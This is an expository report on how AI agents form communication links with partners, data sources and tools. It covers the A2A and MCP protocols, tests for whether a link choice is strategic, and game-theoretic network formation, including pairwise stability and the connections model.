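# How AI Agents Choose Their Communication Links

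## Communication links and who chooses them

In a system of AI agents, a communication link is a connection through which one agent can send information to, or request it from, another agent, a data source or a tool. For example, an agent that books a trip may use separate links to message an airline's agent, read its user's calendar and call a currency converter. In many systems an engineer chooses all the links in advance, but in others the agents choose some of them while they work.

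Economists studied this problem before AI researchers did. *Building social networks under consent* (Gilles, 2019) traces the game theory of network formation, in which people or firms decide whom to connect with, to a 1988 paper by Aumann and Myerson. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) describes early machine-learning systems, such as CommNet and DIAL from 2016, that let neural networks learn what to send each other but connected every agent to every other. According to *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026), early language-model frameworks such as CAMEL, MetaGPT and AutoGen relied on fixed roles and workflows, and only later methods adapted the connections to the task.

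### Agents, links and topologies

*Graphs Meet AI Agents* (Bei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as a model that perceives its environment and makes autonomous decisions to achieve specific goals. A message is anything an agent sends over a link, such as a sentence, a file or a list of numbers. A link exists as long as an agent can send messages over it, even if it sends none.

The topology is the pattern of all links in a system. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a star, all agents communicate through a central one, and in a complete network, every pair has a link. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) cites a rougher division into layered, centralised and decentralised structures, plus the shared message pool, where agents post to and read from a common store instead of messaging one another.

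In Gilles's notation, a network on *n* agents is any subset of the possible pairs, from the empty network (no links) to the complete one (every link). Four agents make six pairs, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible networks. If it matters who sends to whom, there are twelve ordered pairs and 2¹² = 4,096 networks. Ten agents make 90 ordered pairs, which gives 2⁹⁰ networks.

A link is directed if information flows one way, as when agent A reads what agent B posts and B gets nothing from A. It is mutual if both can send. Consent, meaning who has to agree before the link exists, is separate from direction. Reading a public web page and reading a company's private database are both directed links, but only the second needs the owner's permission.

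Economists have modelled both rules. In *A Noncooperative Model of Network Formation*, Bala and Goyal (2000) let one agent open a link without the other's consent, and only the agent that opens it bears the cost. The consent rule goes back to Myerson. Each agent *i* sends every other agent *j* a signal, 1 for "willing" and 0 for "unwilling", and the link between them forms only if both signals are 1, so either agent can block it. Gilles finds one-sided formation unnatural as an account of social and economic life. That objection is much weaker for software, which routinely fetches public pages without asking permission.

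Links between AI agents sometimes need consent. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol Google released in April 2025, lets one agent delegate work to another. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page for A2A tasks lists a REJECTED state, which means the receiving agent has decided not to perform the task. The agent can reject the task at the outset or later, once it has determined that it can't or won't continue.

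An agent's option set consists of the links it is able and allowed to choose from at a given moment. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a working document for a possible internet standard), distinguishes between discovery before a task, for instance from a local file, and discovery during the task, when the agent finds it needs help and queries a directory. An option set can therefore grow or shrink during a task.

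### Partners, data sources and tools

An agent may link to another agent, called a partner. In *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) gives the example of a planning agent that hands a routing job to a vendor's agent it has had no prior contact with. A sample request in the same guide is for a route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport without tolls. The planning agent sees a description of the vendor's agent and the progress of the task, but not that vendor agent's model, memory or tools.

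The other two kinds of link connect an agent to things that are not agents. A data source, such as a user's calendar, supplies information. A tool is a program, such as a calculator, that the agent can call to do something. The distinction is not sharp, because an agent can read a database's table structure as data and then call a search function on the same database as a tool.

### How the agents work

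Much of the research uses agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, observes what happens and receives a reward, a number that scores the outcome. Over many rounds, the training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does given what it observes, to raise the total reward. Sending a message or staying silent is one more action the policy can select. With several agents, someone must also decide how their rewards relate. Under a shared reward, all agents train on the same payoff, so a link that helps the team helps every member, although no one can tell from the reward alone which agent earned it. Under mixed motives, the agents' payoffs partly agree and partly conflict. Zhu and colleagues describe a game in which an agent earns a reward for eating food and a larger one for attacking another agent; with communication, the agents can learn to share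 the food instead.

A language-model agent runs on a large language model that has already learned general knowledge from text, so it needs no separate training for each task. Bei and colleagues add memory and the ability to call tools as further features. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) notes that without tools, the model lists the steps and the user has to carry them out. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for the custom connection that every new data source had required.

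Model Context Protocol's (MCP) *Architecture overview* describes how an AI application gives a language model access to tools. A program called a server offers tools and data sources. The application requests a list of tools from each server it is connected to, and each entry gives a tool's name, description and expected inputs. The application merges the lists into one registry that the model can access. If the model picks a weather tool, for example, the application sends the server the tool's name and a city, and the server returns the answer as text. An MCP tool is a program on such a list, and a tool connection is the link that lets the agent call it.

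### Who chooses

In the simplest case, the designer fixes the topology before the agents start. *Learning Transferable Topology Priors for Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration Across Domains* (2026) describes chains, stars and trees as the usual patterns for language-model agents, effective but often inflexible when tasks vary. A designer can also fix a rule instead of a pattern. In the DGN system, each agent communicates with its three nearest neighbours, so the links change as the agents move. The agents do not choose these links, so a changing topology does not by itself show that agents choose their links.

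A second possibility is a trained controller that sets the links for the whole team. SchedNet, for example, learns a scheduler that lets only a limited number of agents broadcast at a time. Such a controller can take account of the whole team at once and limit traffic. According to *Agent Q-Mix* (2026), however, it creates a central bottleneck that limits how far agents can adapt their communication while they work.

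An agent can also choose its own links. In many trained systems, it uses a gate, a learned on-off decision about whether to send or receive a message. A language-model agent may instead read descriptions of several partners or tools and pick one by name.

Zhu and colleagues sorted 32 systems along these lines, which gives an idea of the proportions in the early literature. The designer predefined the links in 21 systems (13 of which connected all agents), four systems learned a global policy for the team, and individual agents decided in the other seven. Agents that choose their own links are not necessarily self-interested, and only two of those seven systems, IC3Net and LSC, also appear in the survey's list of systems tested with self-interested rewards. The other five learned to communicate in cooperative settings.

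In *Agent Q-Mix*, each language-model agent selects its own communication action, and these selections together determine the full network. The agents are trained cooperatively, however, so they have learned to select what serves the team. Describing a chosen link therefore requires stating both who made the decision and whose payoff it served. An agent that picks links for its own ends differs from an *Agent Q-Mix* agent only in whose payoff it serves, and its choice is strategic only if it also depends on how the agent expects others to respond.

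### Why an observed link exists

Whether agent C consults agent D depends on which candidates C saw, which of them it picked, and whether D accepted. So even if a system's logs show that C always consults D, C may not prefer D.

In this example, four agents review documents. A finds 90% of errors, B 80%, C 70% and D 60%, and all four know these figures. Each wants one second opinion, from the most accurate reviewer available. For now, no agent can refuse a request. The table shows each agent's pick under two option sets.

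| Agent | Picks, if it sees all the others | Picks, if a directory lists only one colleague |
|---|---|---|
| A (90%) | B | B |
| B (80%) | A | A |
| C (70%) | A | D |
| D (60%) | A | C |

With the full list, B, C and D all consult A, which makes A a hub, an agent with many more links than most. With the short list, the system splits into two pairs, one of accurate agents and one of weaker agents. No agent prefers similar agents, and C would consult A if A were on its list, but an observer would probably see homophily in the second network, meaning a tendency to link to agents with similar attributes.

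If the agents see the full list again but can also refuse requests, A accepts B's request and turns C and D away. C and D then go to their second choice, B, which accepts everyone. B now has three incoming links and A has one, although C and D both rank A above B. The agents' preferences were the same in all three cases, but each case produced a different network.

The three causes multiply:

Pr(link) = Pr(seen) × Pr(picked, if seen) × Pr(accepted, if picked)

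If a candidate never refuses, an agent that sees it 90% of the time and picks it in 20% of those cases will link to it 18% of the time. An agent that sees it only 20% of the time but picks it in 90% of those cases will also link to it 18% of the time. We therefore can't tell from the link's frequency alone whether the agent strongly prefers the candidate or the directory often shows it.

Economists have studied this problem in human networks. Alvarez, Pinto and Ponczek (2022), in *Homophily in preferences or meetings?*, model friendship in two steps. A meeting process selects an ordered pair (*i*, *j*), and then *i* forms or keeps the link if its utility with the link, plus a random taste term, is at least as high as its utility without it. The link does not need *j*'s acceptance, because a pupil can name a friend who does not name them back. To separate the two steps, the researchers needed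 a variable that affects who meets whom but not who likes whom, and they used the distance between two pupils on the alphabetical class list. Their data came from 30 primary schools in Recife, Brazil, at two points in 2014.

Their estimates suggest that both steps shaped the friendships, but that preferences mattered more. When they removed the bias in meetings from the model, pupils still sorted themselves by cognitive skill as much as before, but when they removed preferences, friendships across skill levels became more likely. It is unclear how far this applies to other networks, but the method shows what is needed to find out. *A Network Formation Model Based on Subgraphs* (2016) raises the same difficulty for ties between castes in villages, where a bias in who meets can be mistaken for a bias in whom people prefer.

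The model of Alvarez and colleagues also assumes that every pair has some chance of meeting. This is often false for AI agents. A2A's *agent discovery* documentation allows developers to write a partner's details directly into an application, in which case the agent has no chance of meeting a partner that wasn't written in. Data on the agent's picks, however much there is, then can't show what it would have done with that candidate.

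In other ways the causes are easier to separate for software than for schoolchildren, because an operator can record each stage. Under A2A, an agent publishes a "card" that lists its skills. Ghumare notes that a routing agent reads those skills when it decides whether to send work, which makes the examples on a card "closer to product copy than to documentation". The directory that supplies the cards affects which agents the routing agent sees, the cards affect which one it picks, and a REJECTED task records that the chosen agent refused.

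The Model Context Protocol specification for tools has the same stages. Servers may vary the list of tools with the caller's authorisation, so two copies of one agent can have different options if their users hold different permissions. The tools are "model-controlled", meaning the language model can discover and call them automatically. A call can still be refused after the model chooses a tool, since servers must enforce access controls and the specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. If an agent never uses a certain tool, the tool may have been missing from its list, the model may not have chosen it, or the server or a human may have refused the calls.

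## What makes a choice of link strategic

An operator can tell from logs that an agent saw a candidate, picked it and got a reply, but not why the agent picked that candidate. The agent may have taken the first name on the list, or it may have predicted how the candidate would treat its request. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) raises the same problem for experiments in which language models play games, where researchers have tended to report what the agents did but not the decision rule behind it.

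The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes its subject as situations in which each agent's best action depends on what it expects the others to do.

### Four grades

Links fall into four grades, according to what the choice depends on:

- An assigned link does not depend on the agent's decision at all. A designer, an operator or a controller sets it.
- A biased choice follows the order of the options, their names, or the agent's habits, such as returning to the last partner. It stays the same when payoffs change.
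- A payoff-responsive choice changes when the agent's own payoff from the link changes, for example because the link becomes more expensive.
- A strategic choice changes with the agent's own payoff and also with the response the agent expects from others.

Say an agent needs a document checked and can ask reviewer X or reviewer Y. A correct check is worth 10 to the agent. X is right 90% of the time and Y 80%, and each charges 2, so X is worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 and Y is worth 6. X also comes first on the list. We would expect a link to X under all four grades, so we can't infer the grade from watching the agent. The table shows what happens when we make each of four changes separately.

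| Change | Assigned | Biased (takes the first name) | Payoff-responsive | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| Y comes first on the list | X | Y | X | X |
| X's fee rises from 2 to 4 | X | X | Y | Y |
| X's incentives change, but its description does not | X | X | X | Y |
| Other agents can see the pick | X | X | X | Y |

The higher fee lowers X's value to 5. Incentives change if X's operator starts paying it by the number of documents it finishes. A strategic agent then expects X to hurry, and if the agent thinks X's accuracy will fall to 70%, X is again worth 5. In the last row, other agents copy any pick they can see, so X would have a queue, which lowers X's value to the agent by 2, while Y has spare capacity.

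An agent that picks X every time would produce the same column as an assigned link. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can replace the agent with a program that picks at random, which will not change the link if it was assigned.

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) gives a clear example of assigned links. Ten identical language-model agents play a game for twenty rounds. After the first round, a manager decides which agents can observe which others' past actions, and then keeps that network fixed. The agents choose their moves in the game but not whom they observe.

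The word "strategic" is often used more loosely. In *Strategic Origins of Network Structure* (2026), individuals start with random links and shift them towards each type of partner in proportion to the payoffs they have received from that type. They don't need to anticipate anything, so their choices are payoff-responsive in this report's terms.

### Running the tests

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2018), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, define the top grade, a strategic decision rule, as one that is both other-responsive and dominance-responsive. A rule is other-responsive if it behaves differently in at least one pair of games that differ only in the other players' payoffs. It is dominance-responsive if it always changes its behaviour when an action goes from being the agent's best to being worse than some alternative, in both cases whatever the others do.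 Because one pair of games is enough to establish other-responsiveness, a reliable change of link between two such games shows that an agent's rule is other-responsive, but an experimenter who sees no change may have tried the wrong pair.

The dominance condition is deliberately weak because a test based on small payoff changes can mislead. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which Row wants to match Column's move and Column wants to mismatch. One of Row's prizes for playing Top is multiplied, while Column's prizes stay the same. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its own play alone, Row still plays Top half the time and only Column's play changes. A perfectly strategic Row player would therefore seem to ignore its own prize. To avoid this problem with links, the change in cost should be large enough to make the link the worse option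 whatever the others do.

Foster's design is useful because changing Row's prize tests two grades at once. The prize is Row's own payoff, but for Column it is the opponent's incentive. As Row, all six language models responded to their own prize when they reasoned before answering, and at the largest prize they chose Top in 95 to 99.7% of replies. As Column, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose Left in 33.6% of replies at the middle prize and 23.1% at the largest. Equilibrium also predicts a fall, but from 25% to 12.5%. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model with publicly available weights, stayed at about 47%. It was payoff-responsive as Row and biased as Column, where it picked the first-listed action in 95.5% of replies. These were moves in a small game, not choices of link, but they show that a grade describes a choice in a particular setting, so one agent can earn several.

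Foster could detect Nemotron's bias because each prompt had 12 versions, which combined three pairs of letters as names with both ways of assigning the letters and both orders. Shuffling alone would not have been enough, because the average over all the versions, 47%, looks like an even mix. The bias appears only when one compares the versions.

Testing an agent by changing the incentives of its partner, X, takes more care. The agent has to know about the change, or its failure to react is uninformative. But if it finds out by receiving worse reviews from X, a payoff-responsive agent will leave X just as a strategic one would. A cleaner test is to announce X's new pay scheme before X has done any work under it, while keeping the fee and the listed accuracy the same. If the agent leaves at that point, it has anticipated what X will do.

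Experiments that make an agent's choice visible also need a control, because a language model might react just to the words "others can see your choice". The experimenter can add a condition in which others see the choice but can't act on it. A strategic agent should change its link only when others can respond.

### Whether software can expect anything

The definition of a strategic choice refers to an agent's expectations, and it is not obvious that a program has any. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) discusses this problem for chess computers. One can predict a computer's next move from its physics (the physical stance), from its program (the design stance), or by crediting it with information and goals and working out which move would be most reasonable (the intentional stance). Dennett thought the intentional stance was a human opponent's best hope of predicting the computer's move,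 because the best chess computers of the day were already too complex to predict in the other ways.

Dennett regarded the stance as a pragmatic choice and did not claim that the computer really has beliefs. The same person can treat the machine as a rational opponent during the game and as a mechanism when repairing it. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) applies the term "intentional system" to anything predictable from this stance, "whatever its innards".

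Philosophers disagree about what a successful prediction of this kind proves. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the stance as a tool that implies nothing about a system's real nature. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if ascribing agency to a system is useful, this is at least good evidence that the system is an intentional agent. A standard worry is that such a view is too generous. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that some versions seem to imply that thermometers have beliefs, and that one response is to require further background conditions.

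The modest reading is enough for links. When we say "the agent expects X to hurry", we predict that the agent will leave X once it learns of X's new pay, and an experiment can prove that prediction wrong. Such ascriptions are less dependable for language models. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a model's beliefs change easily with context, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If an expectation disappears when the experimenter rewords the prompt, it is of little use for predicting the agent's next link.

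*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. This causal definition is close to the grades used here. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably change it if the firm learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

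Kenton and colleagues describe a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so a mouse that chooses right gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and a mouse that chooses left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenters put the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. The experimenters can also make getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, its position mattered to it only as a means of getting cheese.

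The same test works for links. If the agent's reward no longer depends on the review it receives, an agent that valued X only for its reviews will stop reacting to changes in X's accuracy. The definition does not require the agent to be conscious, so *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) describes it as functional.

### Hard cases

A router that sends data along the path with the lowest measured delay is payoff-responsive because it reacts only to that delay. It moves away when others crowd its path, but if it received a notice that others were about to switch to its path, it would stay until the delay rose. A router that picks the path with the best worst case is more cautious but no more strategic. Wright and Leyton-Brown call this rule maxmin and describe it as the safest choice against hostile agents. It uses only the agent's own payoffs, so a change in the others' incentives can't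 affect the choice.

A router that minimises the total delay of all users responds to others' payoffs, but Wright and Leyton-Brown still class such welfare rules as nonstrategic. An action can go from best to worst for the router itself while the total for everyone stays the same, and the router's choice would not change.

When agents share a reward, an experimenter can't change a teammate's payoff without also changing the agent's own. The method of Kenton and colleagues is similarly limited, because it attributes all the decisions of a human and a robot with one shared payoff to a single agent. Instead of changing payoffs, an experimenter can change what a teammate knows or can do, and check whether the agent changes its links before it sees any results.

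Another hard case is an agent that links to the most popular partner. It may do so out of habit, or strategically, because it expects the partner to get useful information from the many others linked to it. It may also take popularity as a sign of quality, which would make the choice payoff-responsive. The resulting network doesn't show which explanation is right. *Strategic Origins of Network Structure* makes this point more generally, since the stable networks in its model are stable under any rule for updating links that favours partners who yield higher payoffs.

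Two interventions help show why an agent links to a popular partner. If the experimenter tells the agent exactly how good each partner is, popularity adds no information about quality, and an agent that used popularity only to judge quality should stop following the crowd. The experimenter can then announce that the other agents are about to leave the popular partner, while keeping the displayed number of links the same. An agent that follows that number out of habit stays, while a strategic agent leaves if it wanted to be where the others are.

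An agent's stated reasons are a poor substitute for these tests. An agent may explain at length that it chose X because of how Y would respond, and still choose X when the explanation no longer applies. Foster found a similar mismatch between reasoning and choice in a sample of replies from Gemma 4, one of the six models. In all 16 replies, the model worked out the equilibrium, which requires a random mix, and then gave a reason for picking one action. In one, it noted that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, but chose Top because it had to choose something. If an agent gives strategic reasons but its links don't depend on payoffs, its choice is graded as biased, because the grade is based on the links.

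### Whether training makes a policy strategic

Imagine a gate in a game with mixed motives. During training, opponents overheard messages and used them against the sender, and the gate learned to fall silent whenever an opponent was near. Training has now ended, and the gate no longer changes. One can argue that its silence is strategic as follows:

1. During training, the reward for sending a message depended on how opponents responded to it.
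2. The training algorithm reinforced whatever earned more reward.
3. The gate is therefore silent because opponents exploited messages. If they had ignored them, training would have produced a gate that sends.
4. A choice that depends in this way on the agent's own payoff and on others' responses is strategic.
5. So the gate's silence is strategic.

The third step can be false. If each message also used energy, the gate might have learned to stay silent for that reason alone. Retraining the gate against opponents that can't receive the messages would show which explanation is right.

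The fourth step is the more serious problem. Suppose the opponents' payoffs change so that they would now gain by helping the sender. The gate still stays silent and misses the help, because its silence depends on how opponents responded during training, not on how they would respond now. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about thermostats. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would not adapt, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. By their definition, the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They say the same about most policies trained by reinforcement learning, which would change only if someone retrained them.

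Defenders of the argument can reply that whether a system counts as an agent depends partly on how it was trained. Kenton and colleagues themselves think that the relevant notion of agency often includes the training process, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Dennett reasons similarly that if natural selection has shaped unfamiliar creatures on a distant planet, an observer can assume that their behaviour usually suits their needs and can ascribe goals to them on that basis. Others leave out this history. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a definition of agency that depends only on the finished machine.

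This reply supports a weaker conclusion than the argument's. Dennett's assumption holds for conditions like those that shaped the creature, and he warns that intentional predictions fail where the design has weaknesses. The gate has such a weakness when incentives are new. If the training process is included, the gate and its training together respond to others, rather than the gate alone. Even this larger system responds to the opponents' incentives only if the opponents also learn, because changing the payoffs of scripted opponents has no effect.

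A frozen policy can still vary its choices with the response it can expect. If training included both hostile and helpful opponents, and the gate could observe which kind it faced, it may have learned to send messages to the helpful ones. Language models can also adapt during a game, because earlier moves are part of their input. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) switched opponents in the middle of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. The language models recognised the switch and adapted, though less well than human players.

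Training against other agents is a good reason to test a policy for strategic choice, but it can't replace the test. Anyone who wants to predict what the trained gate will do after its opponents' incentives change has to test that gate. Its training history is more useful for predicting what a retrained version would do.

### Deception, selfishness and harm

An agent can choose its links strategically without deceiving anyone. In the model of *Truthful Communication and Exclusive Information Clubs* (2026), agents pay for their links, and each link needs both sides' consent. An agent earns more when its action fits an unknown fact about the world and when it coordinates with the agents it is linked to. Agents choose their links by considering how others will respond, and in some of the resulting networks, every agent does best by telling its neighbours the truth.

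A strategic choice of link doesn't have to be selfish. An agent's "own payoff" is whatever reward or goal guides it, and this can include other people's welfare. For example, a hospital's scheduling agent whose goal is to shorten patients' waits makes a strategic choice if it avoids a popular laboratory because it expects other hospitals to send their samples there.

Harm is a separate matter, and intended harm differs from harm that is a side effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, which also destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would not want the fire if he were certain to get the money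 anyway. Destroying the car was a side effect, because he would still want the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

Suppose an agent reads from data source S instead of T, which slows S down for a competitor. The experimenter can arrange for the competitor to slow down just as much if the agent uses T. If T is then just as good for the agent, the agent intended the slowdown. If the agent still prefers S because S has better data, the slowdown was a side effect. Agents can also do harm without any strategy. If a hundred agents each take the first tool on the same list, they may overload it, even though none of them has considered what the others will do.

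## Stability and efficiency in networks built by self-interested agents

When several agents choose their links strategically, none of them controls the topology. The central concepts in network formation theory are stability and efficiency. A network is stable if no agent wants to cut a link and no agents want to add one. It is efficient if no other network gives the agents a higher total payoff. Much of the theory is about when the agents' own interests lead them to an efficient network.

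### Why the empty network is always an equilibrium

Myerson's consent rule becomes a game if all agents announce at the same time whom they are willing to link to. The usual prediction for such a game is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

The empty network is always an equilibrium of this game, however valuable the links would be. Suppose a link would be worth 5 to each of two agents, but both announce that they are unwilling. If one switches to "willing", the other's refusal still blocks the link, so it gains nothing by switching. The same is true with any number of agents, because no agent can create a link alone. Jackson (2003), in *A Survey of Models of Network Formation*, calls this outcome especially unnatural when links are beneficial. He adds that the game generally has many equilibria, so it predicts little.

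In the earlier game of Aumann and Myerson, pairs of agents decide on their links one after another, and a pair that declined can reconsider if a later pair links. This allows agents to make credible threats, such as agent 1 telling agent 2 that it will link to agent 3 only if agent 2 links to agent 3 first. But the game is difficult to solve beyond very simple examples, and the order in which the pairs decide can change the result.

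### Pairwise stability

Jackson and Wolinsky (1996), in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*, left out the rules of the game and defined stability directly. Let Yᵢ(g) be agent *i*'s payoff in network g, and let g − ij and g + ij be the same network without and with the link between *i* and *j*. The network g is pairwise stable if:

1. for every link ij in g, Yᵢ(g) ≥ Yᵢ(g − ij) and Yⱼ(g) ≥ Yⱼ(g − ij);
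2. for every link ij not in g, if Yᵢ(g + ij) > Yᵢ(g), then Yⱼ(g + ij) < Yⱼ(g).

The first condition exists because either agent can cut a link alone, and the second because a new link needs both agents' consent. In the example with two agents, the empty network fails the second condition because both agents would gain 5 from the link.

The definition of pairwise stability covers only changes to one link at a time. An agent might gain by cutting three links at once but not by cutting any one of them, or a large group might gain by rearranging its links together. Jackson therefore suggests treating pairwise stability as necessary, but not sufficient, for a network to last.

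### The connections model

Jackson and Wolinsky applied this definition to a model of communication, the connections model. An agent benefits from everyone it can reach, but less from those further away, and it pays only for its own direct links. In the version where all agents are alike, agent *i*'s payoff is

uᵢ(g) = Σⱼ≠ᵢ δ^t(i,j) − c·nᵢ

Here t(i,j) is the number of links on the shortest path between *i* and *j*, δ is a number between 0 and 1, c is the cost of a link to each of the two agents it joins, and nᵢ is the number of links *i* has. An agent that *i* can't reach adds nothing. If δ = 0.5, the first agent in a chain of four gets 0.5 from the second, 0.25 from the third and 0.125 from the fourth, and bears the cost c once because it has one link.

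Jackson and Wolinsky proved that with N agents, the efficient network is

- the complete network if c < δ − δ²;
- a star that includes everyone if δ − δ² < c < δ + ((N − 2)/2)δ²;
- the empty network if c is higher still.

The first threshold is what an agent gains by replacing a two-step connection with a direct link. If a link costs less than this, every missing link is worth adding. If it costs more, the agents should connect using as few links as possible, which is N − 1 for N agents. The star is the only network with N − 1 links that puts every pair within two steps. Its total payoff is (N − 1)(2δ − 2c + (N − 2)δ²), which is positive when c is below the second threshold.

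The stable networks follow different thresholds. The table gives both for four agents and δ = 0.5.

| Link cost to each side | Efficient network | Pairwise stable networks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Complete | Complete |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Star | Star, but also a ring (below 0.375) or a chain (above 0.375) |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | Star | Empty only |
| Above 0.75 | Empty | Empty |

In the second row, the agents may build an efficient network or get stuck in a worse one. At a cost of 0.4, for example, a chain is stable with a total payoff of 1.85, although a star would yield 2.1. In the third row, they can't sustain an efficient network. The range of costs in that row widens as the number of agents grows. With ten agents, the star is efficient up to a cost of 1.5, but the agent at its centre wants to cut links as soon as they cost more than 0.5.

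### Four agents and a link cost of 0.6

Suppose each side pays 0.6 for a link. In the star, an outer agent gets 0.5 from the centre and 0.25 from each of the other two outer agents, so its payoff is 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 − 0.6 = 0.4. The centre gets 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 from each of its three links, so its payoff is −0.3. The total is 3 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.9, the highest of any network, but the centre gains by cutting its links.

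The 64 possible networks of four agents have eleven different shapes. The table shows that in every shape except the empty network, some agent gains by cutting a link.

| Network | Total payoff | Who gains by cutting one link |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | No one |
| One pair | −0.2 | Either agent in the pair (−0.1 to 0) |
| Two separate pairs | −0.4 | Any agent (−0.1 to 0) |
| Chain of three, one agent alone | 0.1 | The middle agent (−0.2 to −0.1) |
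| Triangle, one agent alone | −0.6 | Any agent in the triangle (−0.2 to 0.15) |
| Star | 0.9 | The centre (−0.3 to −0.2) |
| Chain of four | 0.65 | Either inner agent (0.05 to 0.15) |
| Ring | 0.2 | Any agent (0.05 to 0.275) |
| Triangle with the fourth agent attached | 0.2 | The agent with three links (−0.3 to 0.05) |
| Ring with one diagonal | −0.5 | Either agent with three links (−0.3 to 0.05) |
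| Complete | −1.2 | Any agent (−0.3 to 0.05) |

The empty network is pairwise stable because a first link would lower the payoff of each agent it connects by 0.1. No other network is pairwise stable.

This example also shows that the result depends on the definition of stability. All four agents have positive payoffs in the chain of four, so they would all gain by moving there from the empty network if they could agree to form three links at once. Jackson describes a stricter concept, strong stability, which rules out any network that some group could profitably rearrange. The empty network is therefore not strongly stable. No other network is either, because a strongly stable network must also be pairwise stable, and only the empty network is.

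How far ahead the agents look also matters. Call the agents in the chain A, B, C and D. B gains 0.1 by cutting its link to A. But C is then in the middle of a chain of three with a payoff of −0.2, so it cuts a link too, and then the remaining pair separates. B ends up with 0, less than the 0.05 it started with. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to keep the link. But Dutta, Ghosal and Ray show that for some payoffs, no equilibrium sustains an efficient network even if agents look ahead.

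### Payments to the centre

The outer agents can keep the star together by paying the centre. If each pays p, the centre gains 0.5 − 0.6 + p from each link, so it keeps the link if p is at least 0.1. Each outer agent is left with 0.4 − p, so any payment from 0.1 to 0.4 sustains the star. Two outer agents have no reason to link directly, because the link would bring each of them only 0.25 more and cost each 0.6.

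The exact payment depends on how the agents bargain. Jackson and Wolinsky consider a rule under which both sides of a link gain equally from having it. Under this rule, the payment in this star is about 0.17 per outer agent, which leaves the centre with 0.2 and each outer agent with about 0.23.

When link costs are low, payments can have the opposite effect. For three agents under the same bargaining rule, with δ = 0.5 and a link cost of 0.3, the efficient network is a chain with a total payoff of 1.3. After payments, the middle agent receives about 0.57 and each outer agent about 0.37. If the outer agents link to each other, they no longer owe the middle agent anything, and all three earn 0.4. The outer agents therefore add the link, although the total falls to 1.2.

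Intermediaries can persist even when agents try to bypass them. Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2005), in *Structural holes in social networks*, study a setting in which directly linked agents split the gains from their interaction equally, while intermediaries take a share when agents are linked indirectly. Agents form links partly to earn these shares and partly to avoid giving them up, yet the resulting network is a star with one agent as the intermediary for everyone else.

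Jackson and Wolinsky proved that no rule for dividing payoffs can always make at least one efficient network stable, if the rule ignores the agents' names and each connected group keeps exactly what it produces. Their proof uses three agents. One link produces a total payoff of 1, two links produce slightly more, say 1.1, and three links produce 1 again. Under such a rule, two agents with a single link must get 0.5 each, and three agents in a triangle must get a third each. The network with two links is efficient, but its middle agent needs at least 0.5, or it will cut a link. That leaves at most 0.3 for each outer agent, so the outer agents link to each other to get a third.

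One solution is a shared reward, which splits the total payoff equally among all agents, including those with no links. Every efficient network is then pairwise stable, because a change that lowers the total lowers every agent's payoff. But with the four agents and a link cost of 0.6, the empty network is also stable, since the first link reduces the total from 0 to −0.2. The star would be stable if it already existed, but agents that start with no links, change one link at a time, and accept only improvements will never build it.

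### Links that need no consent

Nash equilibrium is more useful in Bala and Goyal's one-sided model, because a single agent can add a link to an empty network whenever the link is worth its cost, which that agent bears alone. They found that in various settings, agents who keep adjusting their links quickly reach an equilibrium with a simple shape, such as a wheel or a star, and that these networks are often efficient.

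The shape of the network depends on which way information flows. Suppose each of four agents holds information worth 1 to every other agent, the information loses no value as it travels, and opening a link costs 0.6. If only the agent that opens a link receives information through it, the agents can form a wheel, in which each opens one link to the next. Each agent then receives the other three agents' information and earns 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. If information flows both ways, one agent can open links to the other three. This central agent earns 3 − 1.8 = 1.2, while the others open no links and earn 3. The central agent earns least, but cutting a link would reduce its payoff to 0.8.

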